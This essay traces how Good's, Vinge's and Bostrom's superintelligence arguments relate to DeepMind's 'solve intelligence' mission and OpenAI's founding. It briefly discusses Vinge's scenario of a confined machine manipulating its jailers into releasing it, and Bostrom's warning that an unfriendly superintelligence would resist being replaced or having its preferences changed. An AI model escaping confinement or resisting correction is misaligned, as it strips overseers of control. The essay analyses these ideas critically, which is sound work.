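# "Solve intelligence" and "capture all future value": what AI founders took from superintelligence writing

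## The last-invention argument and the stakes attached to it

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that the first machine to outdo every human at every kind of thinking would be the last thing people needed to invent, because machines could do the inventing from then on. Later writers on artificial intelligence built on this last-invention argument by adding claims about the stakes: whether anyone could control such a machine, how much of the future depended on it, and who would hold the power it brought.

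Founders of AI companies have since described their work in similar language. DeepMind, a London laboratory founded in 2010, set out to solve intelligence and then everything else. In 2019, Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke of capturing the light cone of all future value. A light cone is all the places and times that something done here and now could still affect. The similar language alone shows little about how much of Good's argument the founders accept, because a founder can repeat one part and leave out another. The comparison therefore has to start with the claims in the older texts and the conditions attached to them.

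### Good's argument, step by step

Good spent much of the Second World War at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre, where he worked with Alan Turing and with some of the first electronic computers. He gave talks on machine intelligence in 1962 and 1963 and worked them up into a long paper. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, spent most of his pages on a theory of how brain cells might store meanings, and guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. The argument that made the paper famous takes up three sentences:

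1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore "the last invention that man need ever make".
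5. All this comes with a proviso: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

A machine that beats people at everything intellectual also beats them at engineering, so the step from the definition to machine design needs almost no further argument. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen is harder to support. Even if a machine could design a better one, that doesn't establish how much better the new machine would be or how long designing it would take.

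In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes a process in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. If every generation is 10 per cent more capable than the one that designed it, and takes no longer to build, capability compounds without limit. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 points to 5 to 2.5, they never stop, yet their total never exceeds 20 points. Good's three sentences give no reason to expect compounding rather than diminishing gains. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also starts from Good's paragraph, frames this as a question about the returns on reinvesting intelligence in more intelligence, and calls it an open problem.

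Good concluded that people would not *need* to invent anything more, though they could continue if they liked.

The proviso qualifies only that conclusion. On Good's account, the explosion goes ahead whether or not the machine is docile, and docility determines whether people can safely sit back afterwards. The condition is also odd. It requires the machine to explain to people how to control it, and in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the filmmaker and writer James Barrat points out that this suggests Good did not expect people to work it out for themselves. But a machine that gives honest advice about its own control is already under control to some degree, so the proviso assumes part of what it is meant to secure. In the next part of the passage, which the flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reproduces in full, Good remarks that people seldom made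 this point outside science fiction, and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

### A call to build

Good began the paper by writing, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat connects this with the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, problems that Good thought had grown too complex for people to solve without help. The paper is therefore both the source of the classic warning about control and an argument for building the machine soon.

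Good had held the idea for some years. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, dates it to 1959. In a lecture for IBM that year, Good predicted that people would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines. He said the result could be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

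Good (1962) gave the most detailed version three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby but spent only about a million of them on human forms, so the main difficulty ought to be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby could then be built at many times the expense, and one equal to a baby Newton for a little more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. At that point the machines could take on the hardest problems of science, and medicine would make "giant strides every month".

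Good also expected the end of disease to cause overpopulation and efficient robots to put people out of work, so the machines would have to offer political and economic advice to make up for the problems they caused. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because he feared that several would come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed the two would decide to join up, which he called a possible route to world government.

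An editor's note printed under the essay raised an objection that still applies to promises of this sort. Some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway on them, and human scientists might draw clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. (The editor's example was psychical research, which has not aged well. The general point does not need it.)

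Good guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978. By 1965 he said only that it was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without such a machine. This doesn't refute his argument, which is about what would follow if someone built one, but it suggests that he underestimated how hard it would be to build.

Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant for many years, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. In a 1998 autobiographical note, Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in his opening line should be "extinction".

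### Quotations that stop early

According to Barrat, people who quote Good almost always leave out both the sentence about survival and the proviso. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, drops the proviso by putting a full stop after "ever make", where Good had a comma. History of Information's entry *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* and organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* have the same full stop, though the collection includes the survival sentence. A course page at Roanoke College ends the quotation with an ellipsis.

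An article from CSER, the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, paraphrases Good and loses more of the original. It keeps the last invention and the survival of man but drops the proviso, and it changes "need ever make" to "will ever make". It also places the paper in *New Scientist*, where Good published a separate article, "Logic of Man and Machine", in 1965 (Toon, 2016, *Can machines become more intelligent than man?*). The error suggests that the writer knew the passage second-hand.

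A handful of examples cannot establish that the proviso about docility is "almost always" left out, and some prominent writers include it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom does so in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage available on the reading service Bookmate. Leaving it out also doesn't prove indifference to control. MIRI's same FAQ explains at length how a machine with the wrong motivations could destroy humanity. A founder who mentions the last invention but not docility may have seen only the shortened version, so the omission is weak evidence of what he believes about the danger.

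### Vinge: nobody's tool, and no way to stop it

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the idea its lasting name, the Singularity. He used it for the point at which existing models of the world stop being useful. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, told a NASA-backed symposium that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He thought superhuman intelligence might come from computers, from networks that "wake up", from people merging closely with their machines, or from biologists improving the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

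Vinge included the proviso when he quoted Good, then disputed it. He thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but ignored its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be a tool of humankind than humans are tools of rabbits. He considered two ways of controlling one. The first was physical confinement. Vinge compared the machine to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. The second was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competitors would therefore favour the dangerous kind.

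Vinge also based his case against prohibition on competition. Even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, he wrote, progress would continue, because advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Good's plan for a single machine under the United Nations presupposed the opposite, that rival states could agree on joint control of this technology. Vinge did not advise anyone to race. He thought people were still free to set initial conditions, as one might nudge an avalanche at the start, and he had hoped that enhancing human intelligence would prove a clearly safer path. By the end of the essay he admitted that he could not say it was.

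### Bostrom: how much is at stake

Vinge wrote about the end of the human era without trying to measure what would be lost or gained. Ten years later, Bostrom (2003) tried to measure it in *Astronomical Waste*. He started from the idea that stars are burning now with nobody using their energy, and asked how many lives that energy could have supported.

Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology, the resources of one star might run 10⁴² computer operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. Multiplying the number of stars by the operations per star, then dividing by the operations per brain, shows that the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated human lives at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in colonising the region forgoes 10³⁸ lives, or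 roughly 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person, a count of 10¹⁰ biological humans around each star still gives a loss of more than 10¹³ potential lives per second. Bostrom said that the exact numbers did not matter for his purposes, only that they were huge.

Bostrom's maxim for utilitarians is "Minimize existential risk!", although he grants that figures like these seem to call for the greatest possible hurry. He defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do now is likely to shift the date of colonisation by more than years or decades, so delay would lose little, while failing to colonise at all would lose everything. If the resources stay usable for a billion years, one per cent of that is ten million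 years, so Bostrom reckons that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

That conclusion assumes that the lives of people who do not yet exist count in full and that a future good is worth about as much as a present one. Bostrom also considers a person-affecting view, on which our obligations run mainly to people who exist now or who will come to exist anyway, and failing to create extra people wrongs nobody. Someone who holds this view has a reason to want speed, since a slow and safe path may deliver its benefits only after everyone now living has died of old age. The reason has force only if living people have some real chance of surviving until the benefits come, and Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put that chance below about 1 per cent. Such a person has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of being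 too late, and Bostrom does not settle which matters more. "Astronomical Waste" is therefore not a case against haste on every moral theory.

The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers mostly use Bostrom's title phrase for the loss if expansion into space fails or goes badly. They seldom use it for the loss from delay, which was Bostrom's original meaning.

### Bostrom: who would decide

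In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked what would happen if one project were the first to build a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual fields. His answer depends largely on how fast machines improve. If they improve over decades, rivals can copy each other, hire each other's staff and stay roughly level. If they go from human level to far beyond it in days or months, a project with a lead of a few months may complete the transition before its nearest competitor has begun. That lead could then give it what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to let it dominate the world.

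The holder might use that advantage to establish a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The term is neutral, and covers a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or the machine itself if its makers had lost control of it. That agency could then decide how to use the cosmic endowment, Bostrom's term for the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually reach. These are the same resources as the idle stars in the 2003 paper.

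He did not claim that any of this was close. He stressed the danger that people would probably get only one attempt, because an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent them from replacing it or changing its preferences. The argument about power also has the same gap as Good's. Whether a lead of a few months grows into dominance depends on how fast machine intelligence improves itself, which in turn depends on the returns that Good took for granted.

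Bostrom addressed the problem of ownership with a common good principle, which held that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He thought this still left room for private companies. A firm could adopt a "windfall clause", under which shareholders would keep profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and the rest would go to humanity at large.

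### Three claims that need separating

Founders' statements often run together ideas that these texts support to very different degrees.

The everything-else claim is that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, would bring solutions to most other problems. It is the oldest of the claims. Good made it in 1959 and again in 1962, when he described machines taking over the hardest problems of science. MIRI also makes it, listing benefits from curing disease to world peace, provided the machine has the right motivations. Muehlhauser (2012), a survey of arguments about the intelligence explosion, expects enormous benefits from a controlled explosion and says an uncontrolled one could destroy everything people value. The condition about control appears every time. None of these writers does much to show that the remaining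 problems are unsolved for lack of intelligence rather than, say, experimental data or political agreement, which world peace in particular may require.

Another claim, build-first, is that somebody will build AGI anyway, so a responsible group should do it before others can. Good's opening sentence supports building early, but for the sake of human survival; he does not mention beating a less responsible competitor. The premise that somebody will build it regardless is Vinge's. Bostrom's concept of a decisive strategic advantage explains why it could matter so much who builds it first. Even together, these ideas don't establish the build-first claim, which also requires a group with good intentions that can build them into a machine it controls. Vinge thought such control impractical. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that a race would tempt competitors to skimp on safety, and the main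 argument of "Astronomical Waste" implies that a gain in speed is almost never worth added risk.

The capture claim is that whoever builds AGI could own most of the value created afterwards. The nearest support is again in *Superintelligence*, where one project gains a decisive advantage, forms a singleton and has the cosmic endowment at its disposal. But that scenario is about domination, and a shareholder's right to profits has value only while courts and governments can enforce it. A project able to dominate the world would no longer have to answer to either. Bostrom's common good principle is also a direct objection to keeping the proceeds, and Good wanted his machine under the United Nations. Vinge offers the claim no support, since he doubted that anybody could own such a machine.

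## DeepMind's plan to solve intelligence and then everything else

Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. He has long described its purpose as solving intelligence, then using it to solve everything else.

### The wording since 2010

In a February 2026 interview, published in Fortune as *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma*, Hassabis said that in 2010, when "nobody was talking about AI", the founders started DeepMind with the mission to solve intelligence and then everything else. He said they wanted to be the first company to build AGI and to apply it mainly to scientific problems.

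Records from the time confirm part of this. JPT's *DeepMind and Google*, which reprints the opening of a magazine profile, has Hassabis on a stage by San Francisco Bay in August 2010, talking about approaches to building AGI. So the first step was certainly there. In October 2014 the company's homepage, DeepMind's *Who We Are*, gave the mission in two words, "Solve Intelligence", and explained that the team combined machine learning with neuroscience to build general-purpose learning algorithms. It didn't mention any other problems. (It also dated the founding to 2011, a year later than the company does now.)

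The full slogan had appeared by 2015. IBTimes UK (2015) reported a talk at a Google event where Hassabis called DeepMind an Apollo programme for AI, with more than 100 research scientists. The article gave DeepMind's primary mission as "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else". The claim that the second half dates from 2010 rests on Hassabis's memory. A use before 2015 may well exist, though a young company with no product had little reason to advertise its slogans.

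The idea behind that second half is slightly older than the 2015 report. IBTimes UK's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis aims to create 'artificial intelligence scientists'* describes an interview Hassabis gave to Technology Review in December 2014. He wanted to create "AI scientists" that could study diseases by proposing and testing hypotheses. The usually quoted version, "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else", comes from a February 2016 profile in the Observer, which the EA Forum's entry on DeepMind cites for the wording.

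Official versions of the mission then became milder. Hassabis (2019), in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, wrote that the mission had always been to "unlock answers to the world's biggest questions" by understanding and recreating intelligence. In its sponsor entry for the language-technology conference ACL 2020, DeepMind hoped to find "solutions to thousands of problems". An undated company profile, Built In London's *Deepmind*, keeps the phrase "solve intelligence" but adds that the invention, "guided by safety and ethics", could help society with its most pressing scientific challenges.

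Google formed Google DeepMind by merging DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain. The merged unit's current description of itself has no slogan. It describes a team that builds AI "safely and responsibly" and works on technologies that could advance science and improve billions of lives. Hassabis still uses the old wording, as he did with Fortune.

Google DeepMind's page also still calls Hassabis its chief executive, but on 5 August 2026, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. He continues to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, formerly the chief technology officer, took over running the laboratory. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described the change as one of a series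 of departures at Google as the company struggled to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### One problem in place of all the others

"Solve intelligence" can mean building a system that thinks or explaining what thinking is, and Hassabis has always wanted to do both. In the 2015 talk he suggested that turning intelligence into an algorithm and comparing the result with the human mind might help explain consciousness, creativity and dreams.

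"Everything else" is narrower than it sounds, because Hassabis nearly always talks about science when he explains it. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) lists unsolved problems including the nature of time, gravity and how both fit with quantum physics, but the list doesn't include politics or the distribution of wealth.

Like Good, Hassabis expects an intelligent machine to help solve every other problem. Good expected the machine to design its own successors before it reached the hardest questions, but DeepMind's slogan doesn't require that step. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, whereas Good's ultraintelligent machine would far surpass that mind. Thousands of copies of a system that only matched a very good scientist, and never improved itself, could still work through a long list of problems.

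DeepMind's slogan is easier to defend than Good's argument because it doesn't depend on the open question of how much an AI would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself. But without assuming those gains, there is also less reason to expect dramatic results. Very good scientists have worked on cancer and fusion power for decades, and it isn't obvious that having many more of them would solve either problem.

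The slogan has no proviso either. "Use it" assumes that people will be able to use the intelligence they create. Good made this a condition, and Vinge denied it. A nine-word mission can't include every caveat, though, and DeepMind's founders did worry about control, which they addressed elsewhere.

### Contracts and committees

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and the founders attached conditions. 9to5Google, summarising a profile in The Economist's magazine 1843, reports that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. According to an unnamed person familiar with the deal, the agreement would stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and would give an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created".

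In the 2014 interview, Hassabis said that people at Google needed to be aware of where the work might lead, but that DeepMind was "still playing Atari" and had only reached the first rungs of the ladder. *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence*, a 2017 AFP report, says that DeepMind formed a unit to study the effects of new technologies on society. By 2019 DeepMind also had a blog on AI safety research.

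The 2014 agreement restricted the machine's owner, whereas Good's condition was that the machine itself be docile. A board with sole control of an AGI could keep a company from misusing a system that follows instructions, but the board's formal authority would do little to control a system that doesn't obey. The agreement therefore addressed who should hold the power, a question Bostrom raised the same year, and left researchers to work out how to make the machine docile.

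Even on the question of who would hold power, the 2014 agreement worked only as long as Google respected the ethics board. DeepMind's founders reportedly sought more independence for several years and failed to get it. Under the August 2026 reorganisation, Kavukcuoglu oversees both frontier research and the consumer app and reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. The announcement does not mention an ethics board, and it is unclear whether the 2014 agreement still binds anyone.

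Hassabis's own message to staff that day came closer to stating a condition. He wrote that AGI felt "close at hand", that people collectively had to get the next steps right for it to go well, and that he was giving up daily management to help influence what came next. A *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, finds two ambitions in him that fit this message. Hassabis wants knowledge for its own sake and hopes to surpass Newton and Einstein at understanding reality. He also identifies with Ender Wiggin, the boy in a science-fiction novel who decides how an encounter between two intelligent species turns out. The reviewer suspects that the two ambitions interfere with each other.

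### What the claim needs

The slogan can come true only if people can build general intelligence, the other problems remain unsolved for lack of intelligence, and whoever owns the system uses it to solve them.

Two essays are useful tests of these premises because they disagree about how much AI will change. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how good the results of powerful AI could be and what would limit them. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world as electricity did, over decades and at a speed that people and institutions set.

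### Building it in general form

Hassabis's main evidence that general intelligence is possible is the human brain. It evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people have used it to invent the scientific method and build jets and computers. He cares about a system's capacity to learn almost anything, and accepts that no finite system can be the best at every task because time and memory are limited.

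The brain shows that matter can be intelligent, but Hassabis treats whether present methods will lead to AGI as an open empirical question. He thinks today's large models will form the backbone of an AGI, but wouldn't be surprised if building one also required a few more breakthroughs as important as the transformer, the design that underlies current language models.

He has also proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1910 to test whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In the conversation with Manyika, published early in 2026, he said that current systems clearly couldn't do this. They could solve difficult problems but couldn't invent a worthwhile hypothesis. They were also inconsistent, since a model that solved olympiad problems might fail at elementary mathematics if someone rephrased the question. He wanted several clear examples of invention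 before he would consider a system a candidate for AGI. By August he felt that AGI was close. AI had moved quickly in those months, but he cited no result from a test of this kind in his message.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that "solving" is the right way to think about intelligence. They describe the history of computing as a ladder of generality, where each rung reduces the work needed to get a computer to do something new. Programmable computers replaced machines built for a single job, machine learning replaced much hand-written programming, and language models will attempt a new task from a plain request. Nobody knows how many rungs remain. If generality arrives by degrees, there is no single point at which intelligence is solved and work on everything else can begin.

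DeepMind's record fits the ladder better than the slogan. Its most celebrated scientific result came from AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins and can't do much else. AlphaFold is strong evidence that AI can solve a hard scientific problem, but it did so before anyone had built AGI, so it doesn't show that general intelligence is the way to solve other problems.

Amodei mostly takes this premise for granted. He imagines a system more capable than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, running in millions of copies at many times human speed, and asks what it could do.

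### When intelligence is what is missing

AlphaFold is also the best example for examining the premise about what holds problems back. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. The sequence of amino acids in principle fixes the shape, but an average protein could take something like 10³⁰⁰ shapes, and checking them one at a time would take longer than the age of the universe. AlphaFold learned from known proteins which patterns go with which sequences, so it needs to consider only a tiny fraction of the possibilities and can produce a plausible structure in seconds. Within about a year DeepMind had predicted the structures of all 200 million proteins known to science and put them in a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute.

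Hassabis looks for three features in a problem before he sets current AI on it:

1. The problem is a search through an enormous number of combinations, too many for brute force.
2. There are enough data to learn the layout of that space, or a simulator that can generate more.
3. There is a clear quantity to maximise or minimise, such as the score in a game or the free energy of a physical system.

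Protein folding had all three. For data, it had about 150,000 structures that structural biologists had worked out over thirty or forty years, using expensive equipment such as electron microscopes. Hassabis says this was "just about enough". AlphaFold therefore overcame a shortage of intelligence after other people had overcome the shortage of data. Fifteen years earlier, an equally capable system might have had too little to learn from.

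Hassabis thinks many problems fit his description, and names fusion, weather, materials design and mathematics. He also argues that solving some of them might go a long way towards solving the rest. He pictures knowledge as a tree with "root node" problems, each of which opens up new branches of research once solved. That is the most plausible reading of "everything else", because a laboratory would need to solve only the problems on which many others depend. Much of the research in each new branch would still remain to be done, though, and some problems don't fit his description. World peace, which MIRI included among the possible benefits, has no simulator that anyone trusts and no score that all the parties accept.

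Amodei approaches the same question through economics. Economists ask how much extra output comes from adding more of one input while the others stay fixed. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei asks what else a problem needs besides intelligence, and gives five answers. Experiments take time, because cells grow and animals age at their own speed. Some fields lack data, and physicists can't use reasoning to replace measurements that only a larger particle accelerator could make. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very intelligent machine could predict them only a little further ahead. Laws, habits and institutions slow things down, sometimes for good reasons. Finally, physical laws make some things impossible.

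Hassabis accepts something like the third limit. He suspects that ordinary computers will never solve some problems in a practical amount of time, though AlphaFold and AlphaGo, DeepMind's system for the board game Go, have persuaded him that AI can learn more of nature than people assumed. He thinks this is because most natural things have survived some process of selection, which gives them a structure that a system can find.

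Despite the limits he describes, Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He argues that a small number of tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, have driven much of the progress in biology, and that small groups of researchers made many of these discoveries. Often the parts had been available for years before anybody combined them. If so, a shortage of insight was holding the field back, and much more insight would greatly speed up progress. He also thinks most of these limits will loosen over time, because a clever system can design faster experiments or better instruments.

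Narayanan and Kapoor place the bottleneck later. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it, and speeding up the first stage doesn't speed up the others. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little for decades, until they rebuilt their factories and reorganised the work around electricity. Adoption is even slower in fields where mistakes can kill, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it should be.

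AlphaFold is a partial counterexample. Hassabis says that more than 3 million researchers use it, a remarkably fast uptake for a tool that appeared in 2020. But researchers who look up a structure on a website can ignore a bad prediction with little harm, unlike a hospital that gives a patient a new drug.

### A faster laboratory and the same trials

Drug development shows how much depends on which stage gets faster. Hassabis puts the average time from understanding a target to having a drug ready for the market at ten years. Suppose, as an invented example, that four of those years go on discovery and the other six on trials and approval. If AI makes discovery *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the total is

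6 + 4/*s* years.

If discovery takes 4 years of a 10-year process, doubling its speed shortens the process to 8 years. A tenfold gain shortens it to 6.4 years and a hundredfold gain to 6.04. Even if discovery took no time, the rest would still take 6 years, so the whole process can run at most 10/6, or about 1.67, times as fast. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law: the part of a job that hasn't been sped up limits the speed of the whole.

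The example exaggerates the limit in one respect, because it measures only how long each drug takes and ignores how many fail. Hassabis puts the success rate at about 10 per cent. If better design doubled that rate, the same number of trials could bring twice as many drugs to patients, even if none arrived sooner. Cheaper discovery would also let a company develop many more candidates at once, until it ran short of patients and hospitals for the trials.

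Hassabis's main hope is for discovery, where he wants to do nearly all of the search on computers and use the laboratory to check the answers. He says searching this way is hundreds or thousands of times more efficient than laboratory work. The newest version of AlphaFold predicts how pairs of biological molecules interact. He would like to model a whole chain of reactions next, then a yeast cell, and eventually an organism. A realistic virtual cell, which he has dreamed of for over twenty years, would address Amodei's point about the slowness of living things. Building one would require far more information about how cells change over time than AlphaFold needed about fixed shapes. He accepts that drugs will still need human trials.

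Amodei argues that the trials in the other six years are slow partly because many drugs barely work, and it takes many patients to tell a small benefit from chance. By a standard result in statistics, a drug with twice the effect needs roughly a quarter as many patients, so better drugs could shorten trials. If the six years in the example fell to three, the greatest possible gain would rise from 1.67 to 3.3 times. But needing fewer patients wouldn't remove the wait for a slow disease to return or a rare side effect to appear.

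### What has reached patients

Isomorphic Labs is the most direct test of DeepMind's claim in medicine, because Alphabet set it up in 2021 to turn AlphaFold into treatments. Hassabis told Fortune that knowing a protein's shape is only a small part of finding a drug. Chemists also have to know where a compound will attach and what else it will do in the body, and Isomorphic builds further AI systems to predict both. By February 2026 it had about 17 drug programmes and partnerships with the drugmakers Eli Lilly and Novartis.

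None of those drugs had yet reached a human trial. In early 2025 Hassabis expected AI-designed drugs from Isomorphic to be in clinical trials by the end of that year. In February 2026 he said some cancer drugs were at a very early pre-clinical stage, and he hoped to move towards clinical trials by the end of 2026 if they did well. In his August message he reported "extremely rapid and promising progress" but named no drug or trial.

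A one-year delay is common in this industry and is little evidence of whether the drugs will work. It does suggest that the bottleneck is in the slow stages that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise. DeepMind published its solution to protein structure prediction years ago, and Isomorphic has had ample money, the best available tools and their inventor in charge, but it still had to go through those stages. Hassabis's stated aim of solving all disease therefore remains a forecast, with AlphaFold as evidence for its early steps.

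### Mathematics and an enzyme

Mathematics is the field most likely to fit the slogan, because proving a theorem doesn't require growing cells or recruiting patients, and a computer can sometimes check the proof. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), they include a result about the Riemann zeta function, central to the study of prime numbers, and a proof of one special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.

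Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. This leaves very little room for error in the reasoning, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript and that the result is worth having. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain mistakes, and specialists had not had time to check them before their release.

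Even with that reservation, this is much better evidence for the second premise than anything from medicine. These problems seem to have stayed open because nobody was both able and willing to work them out, and machine reasoning resolved many of them at once. It is unclear how far the evidence applies to other fields, because few of them let a computer confirm the answer. The evidence also doesn't settle Hassabis's doubt about creativity. He considers it much harder to think of a conjecture as fruitful as the Riemann hypothesis than to prove a conjecture.

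A less clear-cut example came from biology in September 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A research group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

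Both accounts can be true, since Anthropic claimed only that Claude helped, but they lead to different conclusions about what was holding the work back. If Claude found the system with little assistance, the missing ingredient was insight. The case looks more like AlphaFold, where slow experimental work came first, if Claude relied on four years of other people's findings. The enzyme is weak evidence for either view until someone establishes which steps depended on what the Copenhagen group had shared.

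### Who points it at what

A system that can cure diseases will do so only if its owner devotes time and computing power to them. Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will automatically advance peace or democracy, and says people will have to work for those outcomes. He is also less sure that AI's benefits will reach poor countries than he is about its advances in biology. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect the results to depend on the organisations that use AI.

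DeepMind has always had to divide its effort between commercial products and scientific or medical work. In 2015 Hassabis described near-term uses that included better YouTube recommendations and predictive healthcare. His account of 2019 covered a method for predicting when hospital patients would deteriorate, research on wildlife in the Serengeti and a system to help people find apps in Google's Play Store. He defends the mixture on practical grounds. Google gave DeepMind the computing power it needed, and he told Fortune that commercial success allows the company to keep offering tools like AlphaFold for free.

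Competition has since changed DeepMind's priorities. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that over the previous year Google DeepMind had moved most of AlphaFold's original authors to other work. Some went to Isomorphic or to projects on enzymes, fusion and genomics, and others to projects built around Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model. Nearly a quarter of the full-time authors had left. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, had joined an internal team trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI coding, then announced he was leaving for Anthropic.

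Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's scientific work, said that for nine years the lab's strategy was to give each project a single grand challenge, and that "the strategy has evolved". The lab now also builds Gemini-based systems to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of research.

Randolph found in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, in Scientific American, that scientists weren't alarmed, because AlphaFold had largely done what it was built to do and researchers elsewhere were already continuing the work. The new strategy is also closer to DeepMind's slogan than the old one was. AlphaFold tackled one of the problems in "everything else" directly, whereas building a general system that helps with any of them puts intelligence first. For both reasons, the change isn't simply a case of science losing out to commerce.

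But the owner of a general system can use it for whatever it most needs. A protein-folding program couldn't win customers who wanted code, while Gemini is useful for both science and sales, and a company under pressure from rivals has to choose between them every day. Hassabis has made it fairly clear that he favors science. He has always said that the most important use of AI is to improve human health, and when he left the daily management of Google DeepMind, he said he would give more of his time to Isomorphic.

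## Danger as a reason to build first

In early 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator (YC), warned that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. By the end of the year, he and Elon Musk had launched OpenAI to help build human-level AI. The claim that AI's danger is a reason to build it first connects the warning to the launch. OpenAI's early emails, many of which became public because Musk later sued, show how its founders came to accept that claim and how soon they grew suspicious of each other as well.

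### From the warning to the project

In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear but less likely to kill everyone. He also thought the machine could be this dangerous without being evil, because it might need resources that people were using and get rid of those people much as we wash bacteria off our hands.

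His account of speed resembles Good's. He wrote that human-written programs and computing power were improving exponentially, and that self-improving software would add another exponential. Progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical", though he allowed that it might also be too gradual for people to notice. He said it might not be possible to survive such a machine. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he began with the need for regulation and admitted that deciding what to do seemed harder the more one thought about it.

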